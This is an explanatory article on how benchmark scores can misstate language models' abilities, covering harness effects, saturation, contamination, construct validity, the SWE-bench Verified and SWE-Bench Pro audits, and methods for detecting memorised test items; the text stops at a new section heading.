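# Finding the limits of capable language models that benchmark scores miss

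## What a test score shows and what it leaves open

A language model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out instructions in text. People find out what these models can do mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, meant for comparing them. Companies quote the scores when they launch a model, and buyers and regulators read them. But a model with a high score can still get a particular task wrong one time in ten, and a low score can come from a fault in the test.

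Results from November 2026 show how uneven language models' abilities have become. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a statement called VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart on the 24th, Beijing time. The question dates from the 1970s and concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added, and computers can calculate it quickly. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranked it as the field's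 most important result of the year so far.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins by mentioning that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. A computer-checked version of that proof is dated 20 November. The paper itself is about a much simpler subject. The researchers showed 18 current models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs at the front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one developer got it wrong.

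The proofs and the mistakes come from different models. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude produced the VP ≠ VNP proof, while Kelly and colleagues tested released models. They also included a question only if at least one model had failed it. Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so most of them were failing questions chosen because earlier models had failed them. Reading only the proofs would not have led someone to predict the mistakes about the mugs.

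### From a question to a score

This invented question could appear in a benchmark: *A shelf has 3 rows of 7 jars. Two jars in the middle row are empty and the rest are full. How many jars are full?* The right answer is 19. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an item.

Each item reaches the model through a harness, the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. For the jars item, the harness might add an instruction to put the answer alone on the last line, withhold a calculator and stop the model after a thousand words. The model writes its reply, and a grader decides whether the reply passes. A grader can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. For the jars item, a few lines of code that compare the last line with "19" would be enough. The score is the share of items that the model passed.

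Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times, because a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. They allowed no tools and no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company usually puts before a conversation. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each answer with a reference answer under written rules, so "ten" counted as 10 and 180 minutes counted as 3 hours. An empty reply counted as a failure.

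Changing any of these choices may change the score, sometimes by a lot. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 under one harness and 99.9% under another.

### Saturation, contamination, construct validity and elicitation

The jar question would be useless for ranking the models of late 2026, because nearly all of them would pass it. When that happens across a whole benchmark, and the top models score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them, the benchmark has reached saturation. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the idea into a formula for how well a single item tells strong models apart:

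d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the item and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ peaks where the two are equal and falls on both sides, so an item that every model passes or every model fails contributes little. As models improve, c rises and easy items stop contributing much. A model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, eighteen months after its release. Once a benchmark is saturated, it no longer ranks the best models well. But models that all score 97% still get 3% of the items wrong, and those may be the items a user cares about.

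The last term in the formula, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how predictable an item has become to developers or their models. Much of this predictability comes from contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's items or answers, or to close copies of them. Developers train models on huge quantities of web text, which can include benchmarks posted online. Esposito and Zhang also include in z deliberate tuning to a test's format or scoring rule, which a developer can do without the model ever seeing an item.

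A fresh, difficult benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The paper treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

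A test score can fail to reflect the ability it stands for without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity.

Elicitation is what a tester does to get a model's best performance on a task. Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer, and Kelly and colleagues ran such models at several levels. Their strictest measure estimates how often a model would get all sixteen attempts right, four at each of four closely related questions. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at the maximum. Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed (86.8% at low effort, 85.8% at its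 highest).

A tester cannot assume that more effort will help, or that it won't. Weak elicitation undermines a claim that a model *cannot* do something, but not a claim about what customers get at the low-effort setting, as long as the claim names that setting.

### Four causes of a pass and four of a failure

A pass on the jar question may reflect an ability to work out such problems or something much narrower, and a failure is just as ambiguous.

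| Result | Cause | How it could arise with the jars |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The skill | The model multiplies 3 by 7, subtracts 2, and can do the same for other shelves |
| Pass | Memory of the answer | The training text contained the question with "19" beside it |
| Pass | A shortcut | Every item in the set gives three numbers in the same order, and "first times second minus third" always works |
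| Pass | A lenient grader | The code looks for "19" anywhere in the reply and passes "either 19 or 21" |
| Failure | A missing skill | The model takes the two empty jars for two empty rows, however the tester words the question |
| Failure | A broken item | The answer key has 21 |
| Failure | A harness that handicaps the model | The length limit cuts the reply off before the last line |
| Failure | Chance | The model writes 19 on most attempts and 18 on this one |

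Memory and shortcuts call for different remedies. Memory helps a model only on items it has seen, or close copies of them, so a tester can rule it out by using new items. A shortcut also works on new items with the same structure. Even if the jar questions were kept secret, a model could still use "first times second minus third", so the tester would have to write a question for which that rule gives the wrong number. Lucky guesses fit best with the lenient grader, because a model that knows nothing can pass a four-option question a quarter of the time by guessing. 40.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used multiple choice at least in part.

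Kelly and colleagues sorted 5,823 failed replies and found that 95% were wrong answers. In another 3% the developer's safety filter had blocked the reply, in 2% the model had reached its length limit, and 0.1% were errors in the harness. They then had a model, Claude Fable 5.2, look for defensible answers among those marked wrong, and it flagged 3%. These low rates of bad items and bad set-ups should not be applied to other benchmarks, because the team had already thrown out 115 of 251 groups of questions for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the models under test.

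Chance mattered far more. On the sixteen-out-of-sixteen measure, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. With only one attempt per question, a benchmark would record both kinds of failure the same way.

Two models can get the same score even when one is much more capable. Suppose each scores 80 on a test of 100 items. The first has the skill for 62 items, remembers the answers to 13 more, and gets credit for 5 wrong answers because the grader is lenient. The second has the skill for 93, but the answer key is wrong for 8 of those, the test harness cuts off 3 replies, and the model slips on 2. The second model can do 50% more tasks than the first, but the scores don't show this.

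Esposito and Zhang have an equation for the general case:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

A model's score s is the sum of its true quality q, a systematic bias ξ, and random noise ε that shrinks as the benchmark's validity B grows. Contamination is one source of ξ. An observer who knows only s cannot calculate q, because ξ and ε are also unknown.

Running the test again averages out noise but does not remove bias. NIST, the US standards institute, took the statistical approach further in its report AI 800-3. It used the results of 22 models on three popular benchmarks to estimate how difficult individual items were and to split the variation in results into its sources. Such analysis is worth doing, and Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed. But it would still rate an item as easy if every model had memorised the answer.

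The equation also gives each model a single quality q, which is a poor fit for a field in which models settle VP ≠ VNP but miscount mugs.

To tell the causes apart, a tester has to change something and measure again. Putting new numbers on the jars keeps the model from relying on a memorized answer, and raising the length limit keeps its reply from being cut off. A person who works through the question will notice that the answer key wrongly lists 21.

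### Stating a limit

A well-formed claim about a limit includes the model and its version, the harness, the family of tasks, the number of attempts, the failure rate and the date. "Models cannot count", the sort of claim people repeat after seeing a picture like the one with the mugs, is too vague to check.

When people report a score, they most often leave out the number of attempts, which can completely change how reliable a model looks. A model that errs on 2% of attempts, independently each time, will make at least one mistake in sixteen attempts about 28% of the time. Reporting habits are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

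With the figures from Kelly and colleagues, the sentence about counting becomes:

In results published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had an estimated 9.8% chance of failing at least once in sixteen attempts at picture questions. The sixteen attempts were four at each of four related questions, and the estimate is an average over 51 such groups. The model ran at its highest reasoning setting, with no tools or system prompt.

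The 95% interval around that 9.8% runs from about 2% to 18%. The new sentence also no longer describes counting, because Kelly and colleagues give each model's results for picture questions as a whole. Only 12 of the 51 groups require counting; the others involve colours, written text, arrows and charts. The paper attributes 23% of all wrong answers to miscounting, but that share would stay the same if every kind of error became ten times rarer, so it cannot serve as a failure rate. Supporting the claim about counting would require each model's results on the counting questions alone.

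Referring to "models" in general is also too broad. On the same picture questions, the small and cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a 95.9% chance of at least one failure. Even the name of a product line is too broad. The chance was 26.1% for GPT-6 Astra, which was out by early September 2026, and 9.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The margins of error just overlap, but a figure published for "Astra" without the version and date may have been wrong by a factor of more than two before the end of the year.

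## Checking the questions and the grader

Finding a bad item among several hundred programming tasks takes much longer than checking the jar question. The best-documented attempts to find such items were on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended each in turn, then withdrew both recommendations in 2026 after checking the items.

### How a SWE-bench item comes about

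Both benchmarks are derived from SWE-bench, whose items come from real software projects on the website GitHub. People report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests, which are short programs that run the code and check what it does. If the project's maintainers like the change, they merge it into the project's code.

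For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests with and without the programmer's fix and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, the harness runs the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, to check whether the problem is gone. It also runs older tests that passed all along, to check whether the edit broke anything else. The model passes the item only if all these tests pass.

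The trouble is that whoever wrote the tests already knew the fix and meant the tests only to confirm it, not to judge every other solution.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to remove flawed items from a benchmark. One such item described a function that ignored its `copy` setting. To pass, a model had to add a deprecation warning in the exact words programmers had agreed on in a discussion it couldn't see. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 items, three per item, for clarity and fairness. OpenAI removed 68.3% of them, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

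### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the items. OpenAI selected the 138 items that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

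They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5% of the items, the tests were too strict and rejected correct fixes over details of how the original programmer had written the code. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and covered features not mentioned in the issue. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One example of over-strict tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue asks for the diagrams to show type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. The tests import a helper function that the original programmer named `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the issue. A model could produce correct diagrams with a helper called something else and still fail, because the test file would crash on the import before checking any diagrams.

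The over-broad example is from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, x = 0 is a solution, which the function misses. The issue describes only this bug, but the original pull request also fixed two others in the same function, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

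That 59.4% of the 138 items is 82 items, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model can pass those fairly, the highest score a model can earn fairly is about 84%. The best model already had 80.9%, so it had failed about 96 items, and flaws in the benchmark could have caused as many as 82 of those failures.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 audited items. OpenAI chose them because a model kept failing them, and faulty tests are one cause of repeated failure, so the rate can't be extended to the other 362. If it held across all 500, 297 items would be flawed and the highest possible score would be near 41%, about half of what the best model actually scored. The other 362 may still have flaws, since the engineers did not examine them. o3 solved them consistently, so few are likely to have tests that reject most correct fixes, but tests lenient enough to pass wrong fixes would also produce consistent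 success.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026) checked all 500 items for over-strict and over-broad tests. Aggarwal and Hu gave each item's issue and tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. They flagged the 117 items (23%) for which both models answered yes. This included 85% of the items that none of the leaderboard's top 30 entries had solved, but 5% of the items that at least 90% of those entries had solved. Because the rate varies this much between groups, the rate in a hand-picked group of items is a poor guide to the rate in the rest.

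### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from the data company Scale AI with 731 public items. Because its makers knew that tests can be over-strict, they gave each item a list of requirements and the names and interfaces that the hidden tests rely on (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Without these additions, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fell sharply.

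The additions were not enough. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the items were broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious items, which then went through two reviews. In one, agents (models that work through a job in many steps, using tools) investigated each item several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each item, and they found 249, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an item whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two.

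Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter had let through, so the true share of broken items could well be higher.

The engineers counted only 482 sound items, or 65.9% of the benchmark. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken items.

Some faults help the model, which explains some of its passes on faulty items. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so they can accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 items, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Even if the best model passed all 69 and every sound item, another 36 passes would need a different explanation. Over-strict tests still accept some correct fixes. A model may pick the same function name as the original programmer because the name is obvious or because the model memorized it in training.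 On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 entries solved an average of 31% of the items that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the other items.

So neither subtracting the broken items from 100% nor the 84% for SWE-bench Verified gives the maximum possible score. GPT-5.2 had passed 31 SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training.

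### Tests that let wrong answers through

An independent auditor had warned about SWE-Bench Pro months before. The day after OpenAI recommended it in February, the auditor posted a review of 100 randomly chosen items, done with the help of Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests. One item asked for users of a forum program to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another item's tests would fail a correct solution, because the original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of" and the tests preserved the mistake.

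*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of lenient tests by checking passing answers one at a time. A model looks for a requirement that the answer might violate and writes a new test for it. The test counts against the answer only if the original fix passes it, the answer fails it, and a second model agrees that the task required that behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium effort with two attempts per item, had 751 passes on SWE-Bench Pro, but 219 of them broke a requirement, which lowered its score from 51.4% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, only 7.6% of its passes broke a requirement.

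An earlier estimate for SWE-bench Verified was much higher. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote extra tests for each item and rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing answers from the top 30 leaderboard entries. In one item, the code has to give a database program a password as text. The original tests only used text passwords, so 25 answers passed even though they didn't convert a numeric password to text. The extra tests lowered the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

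The two studies looked at different models, which may explain some of the gap. They also used different standards. Yu and colleagues built their tests around the original fix, then inspected them by hand and corrected 53 of the 500 new test sets that had become too strict themselves. Still, it is safer to require, as Yao and colleagues did, that new tests check only what the task specifies. The 7.6% figure is probably closer to the truth for a recent model.

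Writing new tests by hand, which OpenAI now recommends, does not solve the problem by itself. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing answers on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark with hand-written tests. Even correct answers may be unwanted. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing answers that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

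### How to run an audit

An auditor should review every item if the budget allows. Otherwise, the auditor can estimate the overall rate of broken items from a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled items are broken, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. The auditor should separately review the items that strong models keep failing, because overly strict tests are common among them, and some of the answers that passed, because lenient tests would otherwise go unnoticed. Each group's results should be reported separately. The failures should come from several developers' models, so that one company's weak spots don't determine which items are reviewed.

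Reviewers should do this kind of work for a living. Before the 2024 screening, OpenAI had its own engineers carefully label 50 items, and developers had to pass a test based on those items to take part. The work is slow. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark by Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, 23 engineers took 404 hours to check 200 suspicious items, or about two hours per item.

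What reviewers see first can affect their judgment. In the July audit, the engineers had to form their own opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the original fix before they could look at the automated analysis or a model's attempt. Otherwise they could easily have just agreed with the filter. A stricter procedure would also withhold the original fix until the reviewer has written down what a correct solution must do, because someone who has seen one solution can easily mistake its details for requirements. This may matter less for model reviewers. When Aggarwal and Hu showed their two judges the original fix, the verdict changed on 5 of 138 items, and asking again without the fix changed 6.

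Reviewers will disagree, and the best way to settle their disagreements depends on the purpose of the review. The 2024 screening used the harshest of three ratings for each item. This discards some good items, which does little harm when plenty remain, but it would exaggerate the problem in a study of how many items are broken. For the July audit, OpenAI sent disagreements and low-confidence verdicts on for further review. Requiring evidence also helps. The engineers working with Dan and colleagues had to cite the file and line behind every verdict.

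Even the harshest-rating rule left at least 82 flawed items in SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that it's hard to imagine every correct fix a test might reject, and few models in 2024 could write such fixes. Dan and colleagues found 161 suspicious items by comparing instructions with tests and original fixes, and another 39 by studying strong models' failed attempts.

Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgment. The original fix must pass the tests, and the untouched code must fail them. An auditor can also delete one piece of the original fix and run the tests again. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the incomplete fix still received full marks on 36 of 106 DeepSWE items. Unless the missing piece was unnecessary, the tests on those items are too lenient. To show that a test is too strict, the auditor needs a correct solution that fails it.

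### Rescoring on the sound items

Once the audit is done, the auditor can score the models again on the sound items only. The list of sound items has to be the same for every model and final before anyone looks at the new scores. The auditor must exclude broken items that models passed as well as those they failed.

Leaving those passes in can change the result a lot. The 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is about 404 passes, and removing the 82 flawed items leaves 418 items. If the model failed all 82, its new score would be 404 out of 418, or 97%. If it passed 31 of them, its new score would be 373 out of 418, or 89%. Rescoring requires the result for every item, because the headline score doesn't show how many of the flawed items the model passed.

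A rescoring has to look for both tests that are too strict and tests that are too loose, because an audit that looks for only one of these faults pushes scores in one direction. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified and then reran 2,186 answers that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 items to the score of each of the top 30 entries. But looser tests also accept wrong answers. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed answers to those items passed too, so they treat the gain of up to 12 percentage points as an upper limit. Stricter tests from Yu and colleagues lowered the top score on the same benchmark by 16.6 points.

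Flawed items can be repaired instead of dropped. Dan and colleagues dropped 89 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro items and repaired 391. Of those repairs, 223 changed only the files that control how the tests run, so the total of 480 is not a count of unfair questions. When the tests enforced something the instructions had left out, the team usually added it to the instructions instead of changing the tests. For example, one item asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required "Sample", but the instructions led models to write "Sample.app", and no model had solved the item. Once the instructions mentioned removing ".app", all five systems that the team tried got it right.

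To check a rewritten instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the old version nor the original fix wrote a solution from the text alone. The item went back into the benchmark only if that solution passed.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining items, failing four. That makes it hard to argue that the old failures showed a general inability to do this kind of work, although the new instructions also give more help than the old ones.

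The 99.4% may be slightly too high. Yao and colleagues found 219 faulty passes on the original set, with two attempts per item, so at least 110 items were affected. The repaired version dropped 89 items for all reasons combined and added a missing check to the tests of one more. If Yao and colleagues' verdicts are right, and the new instructions still contain the same requirements, at least 20 items in the repaired version still have lenient tests.

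### Models as auditors

Most of these audits used models for at least part of the work, mainly because models are cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of auditing 50 complex bioinformatics items at under $15. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a Claude-based auditor over 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7%. Coding had among the lower rates, at 14.1%, while the rate for medical benchmarks was 41.5%.

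The auditor also flagged the pylint and sympy items without having seen OpenAI's post, which is encouraging. But when people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly with 91%. The auditor also found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had fixed on their own. So the 25.7% is a rough estimate, and any single flag could be wrong.

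Using two models to look for over-strict tests can help. On items that people had already labeled, the pair that Aggarwal and Hu used caught 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fair tests. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the pair, but finding that out required human labels. The labeled items were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline items is unknown.

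Models can choose which items people should look at, but with error rates like these, they shouldn't remove items by themselves. The engineers working with Dan and colleagues rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 suspicious items. Letting a model audit a benchmark it will later take is also risky, because if it misreads a question, it may report that the answer key is wrong.

### When the auditor also competes

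OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank. It published the July audit the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A company in that position could be tempted to discard a test that a rival is winning. Even an honest audit can bias the results, because dropping items that one developer's model failed tends to help that developer's models most. OpenAI picked the 138 items in February because its own o3 struggled with them.

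The objection doesn't weaken the main finding much, because people with different interests reached similar conclusions. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro, although they couldn't measure false alarms on that benchmark. Scale AI had an incentive to defend its own product, but its team still found 141 items whose main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never stated.

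The objection is much stronger for individual items and rankings. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing its findings on both benchmarks without the label for each item. He wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner items where they exist. OpenAI could answer most of this objection by releasing its labels. Until it does, nobody outside the company can work out which models would gain if the 249 items its engineers rejected were removed.

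## Finding passes that come from memory or lookup

A model that lacks a skill can still pass a sound, fairly graded test item if it saw the answer in training or looked it up during the test. A tester who suspects this has to find out whether the model had access to the answer, and then how much that raised the score. Showing that a model has seen a test is much easier than showing that its score is too high. In experiments from 2026, some models that had certainly seen a test scored hardly any better on it, so exposure alone doesn't show that a score is too high, though people often assume it does.

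### From copied items to looked-up answers

Verbatim copies are the easiest kind of exposure to detect. If a web page in the training data has the jar question with its answer, "19", beside it, a text search will find the page. Paraphrases and translations are harder to find, because a French worksheet about 21 jars, two of them empty, shares almost no words with the original.

Practice on the same format of task is even harder to detect. If a developer trains a model on thousands of other shelf puzzles with the same layout and the same kind of answer, a search of the training data will find no benchmark items, and part of what the model learns may be real skill at arithmetic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company trained the model on the public items of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, but did no specific training for its successor, ARC-AGI-2. On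 private items, the model scored 94.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap doesn't measure the benefit of practice, because ARC-AGI-2 is a harder test. Measuring that benefit would require a second copy of the model trained without the practice, which only the developer could produce.

When a model looks up an answer during a test, the lookup appears in the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did during the run. Someone has to read the transcript to find it, because checks on the training data can't detect it.

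### Searching for the benchmark's text

If a developer shares its training data, a tester can search it for copies of test items. The tester usually splits each item into short, overlapping runs of words and flags the item if enough of those runs appear in the data. A match proves that the matching text was in the data, but the answer may not have been. Stock phrases and famous quotations cause false alarms, and the search misses copies that have been reworded or translated.

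Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They put the start of each question into a search engine and collected excerpts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the excerpts contained the text of the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

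Those questions are on the web, but the search can't show that any of the six models in the study trained on them. The paper also estimates that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points, a figure it gets by multiplying the average accuracy (74%) by the flagged share (13.8%) and a fixed factor of 0.4. The formula would therefore give a gain even for a model that had not trained on MMLU.

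Some benchmark makers put a marker, a long random string, in every file they publish and ask developers to exclude any document containing it from training. A tester can give a model the start of the string and ask for the rest. Nobody could guess it, so a correct completion proves that some document with the marker got into the training data. That document may have been a web page about the marker, with no test items on it. A model that can't complete the string may still have seen the items, because people who copy questions to other sites often leave out the marker. A developer that filters by the marker will then remove the original files but keep the copies. OpenAI still recommends strict filtering, along with password protection for published benchmarks.

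### Testing what a model remembers

Other methods need only the model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Text that the model has never seen usually contains a few tokens it finds very surprising, and text from its training contains fewer. One common test, Min-K%, therefore looks only at the n least likely tokens in an item, say the bottom 20%, and averages their log probabilities:

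m = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The tester compares m for the benchmark's items with m for similar text that the model cannot have seen. A higher m for the benchmark's items suggests that the model has seen them before, but plain, formulaic wording also raises m. The method doesn't work when a company hides its models' token probabilities, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can weaken the signal, as Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale*.

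Singh also mentions tests that use the order of a benchmark's items and have an exact limit on false alarms. Suppose a file holds 200 items in no particular order. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model was never exposed to the file, each order is equally likely to rank first, so the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. Because the test covers the file as a whole, it can't identify individual items the model was exposed to, and it misses a model that was exposed to the items separately.

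For multiple-choice questions, a tester can hide one of the wrong options, reveal which answer is right and ask the model to write the missing option. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces the missing option word for word has probably seen the question. The six models that Reddy M and Karmakar tested did so for 14.2% of questions on average. But a model can guess some options without having seen the question, such as 40 when the other three are 10, 20 and 30.

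The paper's headline figure is much higher, at 72.5%. It also includes replies that shared half their words with the missing option, and replies to a separate exercise in which the model filled in a word missing from the question, which anyone who knows the subject can often do from context. The results for one model, DeepSeek-R1, look like a fault in the harness. It never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly, yet it partially matched 76.6% of the options, which a long, rambling reply could do by accident. In another experiment, it answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Running the same exercises on newly written questions would have shown how often models produce matches on questions they can't have seen before.

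Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, checked whether such tests detect translated items. They trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions, varying the share from none to all of them, and then tested the models in English. Scores rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral, from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, from 22.0% to 28.4% for Gemma and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. A refined version of Min-K% identified the seen questions no better than chance. For the masked-option test, the researchers shuffled the options and checked whether a model went back to the original positions. Only Llama went back to them far more often than chance.

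Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, because the models trained on more Arabic questions also had more multiple-choice training overall. Gemma started below the 25% that guessing would give, so it had plenty to learn about the format. Still, when an English-language test finds no sign that a model has seen the questions, that is weak evidence that it hasn't. Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in English, Arabic and French and checking whether the answers agree. Agreement mostly rose with exposure to the questions, but answers can also agree because the model is good at the subject. Mistral gained the most on MMLU, but its agreement rose only modestly.

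### OpenAI's probe of three models

The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found many faulty tests, also looked for memorized fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. It left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three models questioned probably differed in ability.

GPT-5 had the item's ID, description, reference fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the other model to reveal what it remembered about the item. GPT-5 could change the standing instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt its approach based on what had worked. After each turn, a judge model labeled how much new information about the item had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". For every strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too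 much away. OpenAI manually reviewed the strong examples it published.

All three models reproduced the reference fix, or exact details from the description, for at least some items. The published examples are not equally convincing. In one of the stronger ones, Gemini 3 Flash got only an item's ID, a project name and number that could not have helped it guess the issue or the fix. It replied that usernames ending in a line break passed a validity check, which was the issue, and gave the fix down to the line numbers.

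GPT-5.2 received the ID and a fragment of the description, about how a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could work out half of the fix from that hint. But the model wrote the two new lines exactly, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the hint.

The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence than it looks. The model named the right file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so they were in the project's code before the fix. A model could know them from an old copy of the project without having seen the fix, and during the actual test it could read them in the code it was given.

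A strong verdict shows that a model has seen the fix, though perhaps in the project's later code rather than in a copy of the benchmark. The source makes no difference to the score. GPT-5 had the answer and could have caused a false alarm by revealing it gradually over the 15 turns. The extra judge checked for this, but a better safeguard would be to run the same probe on fixes written after the models' training ended. OpenAI reported no such control and didn't say how many of the 500 items got a strong verdict. The probe can also miss exposure if a model refuses to recite a fix or remembers only enough of it to be useful.

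On SWE-Bench Pro, the same probe found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### Passing items that should be almost impossible

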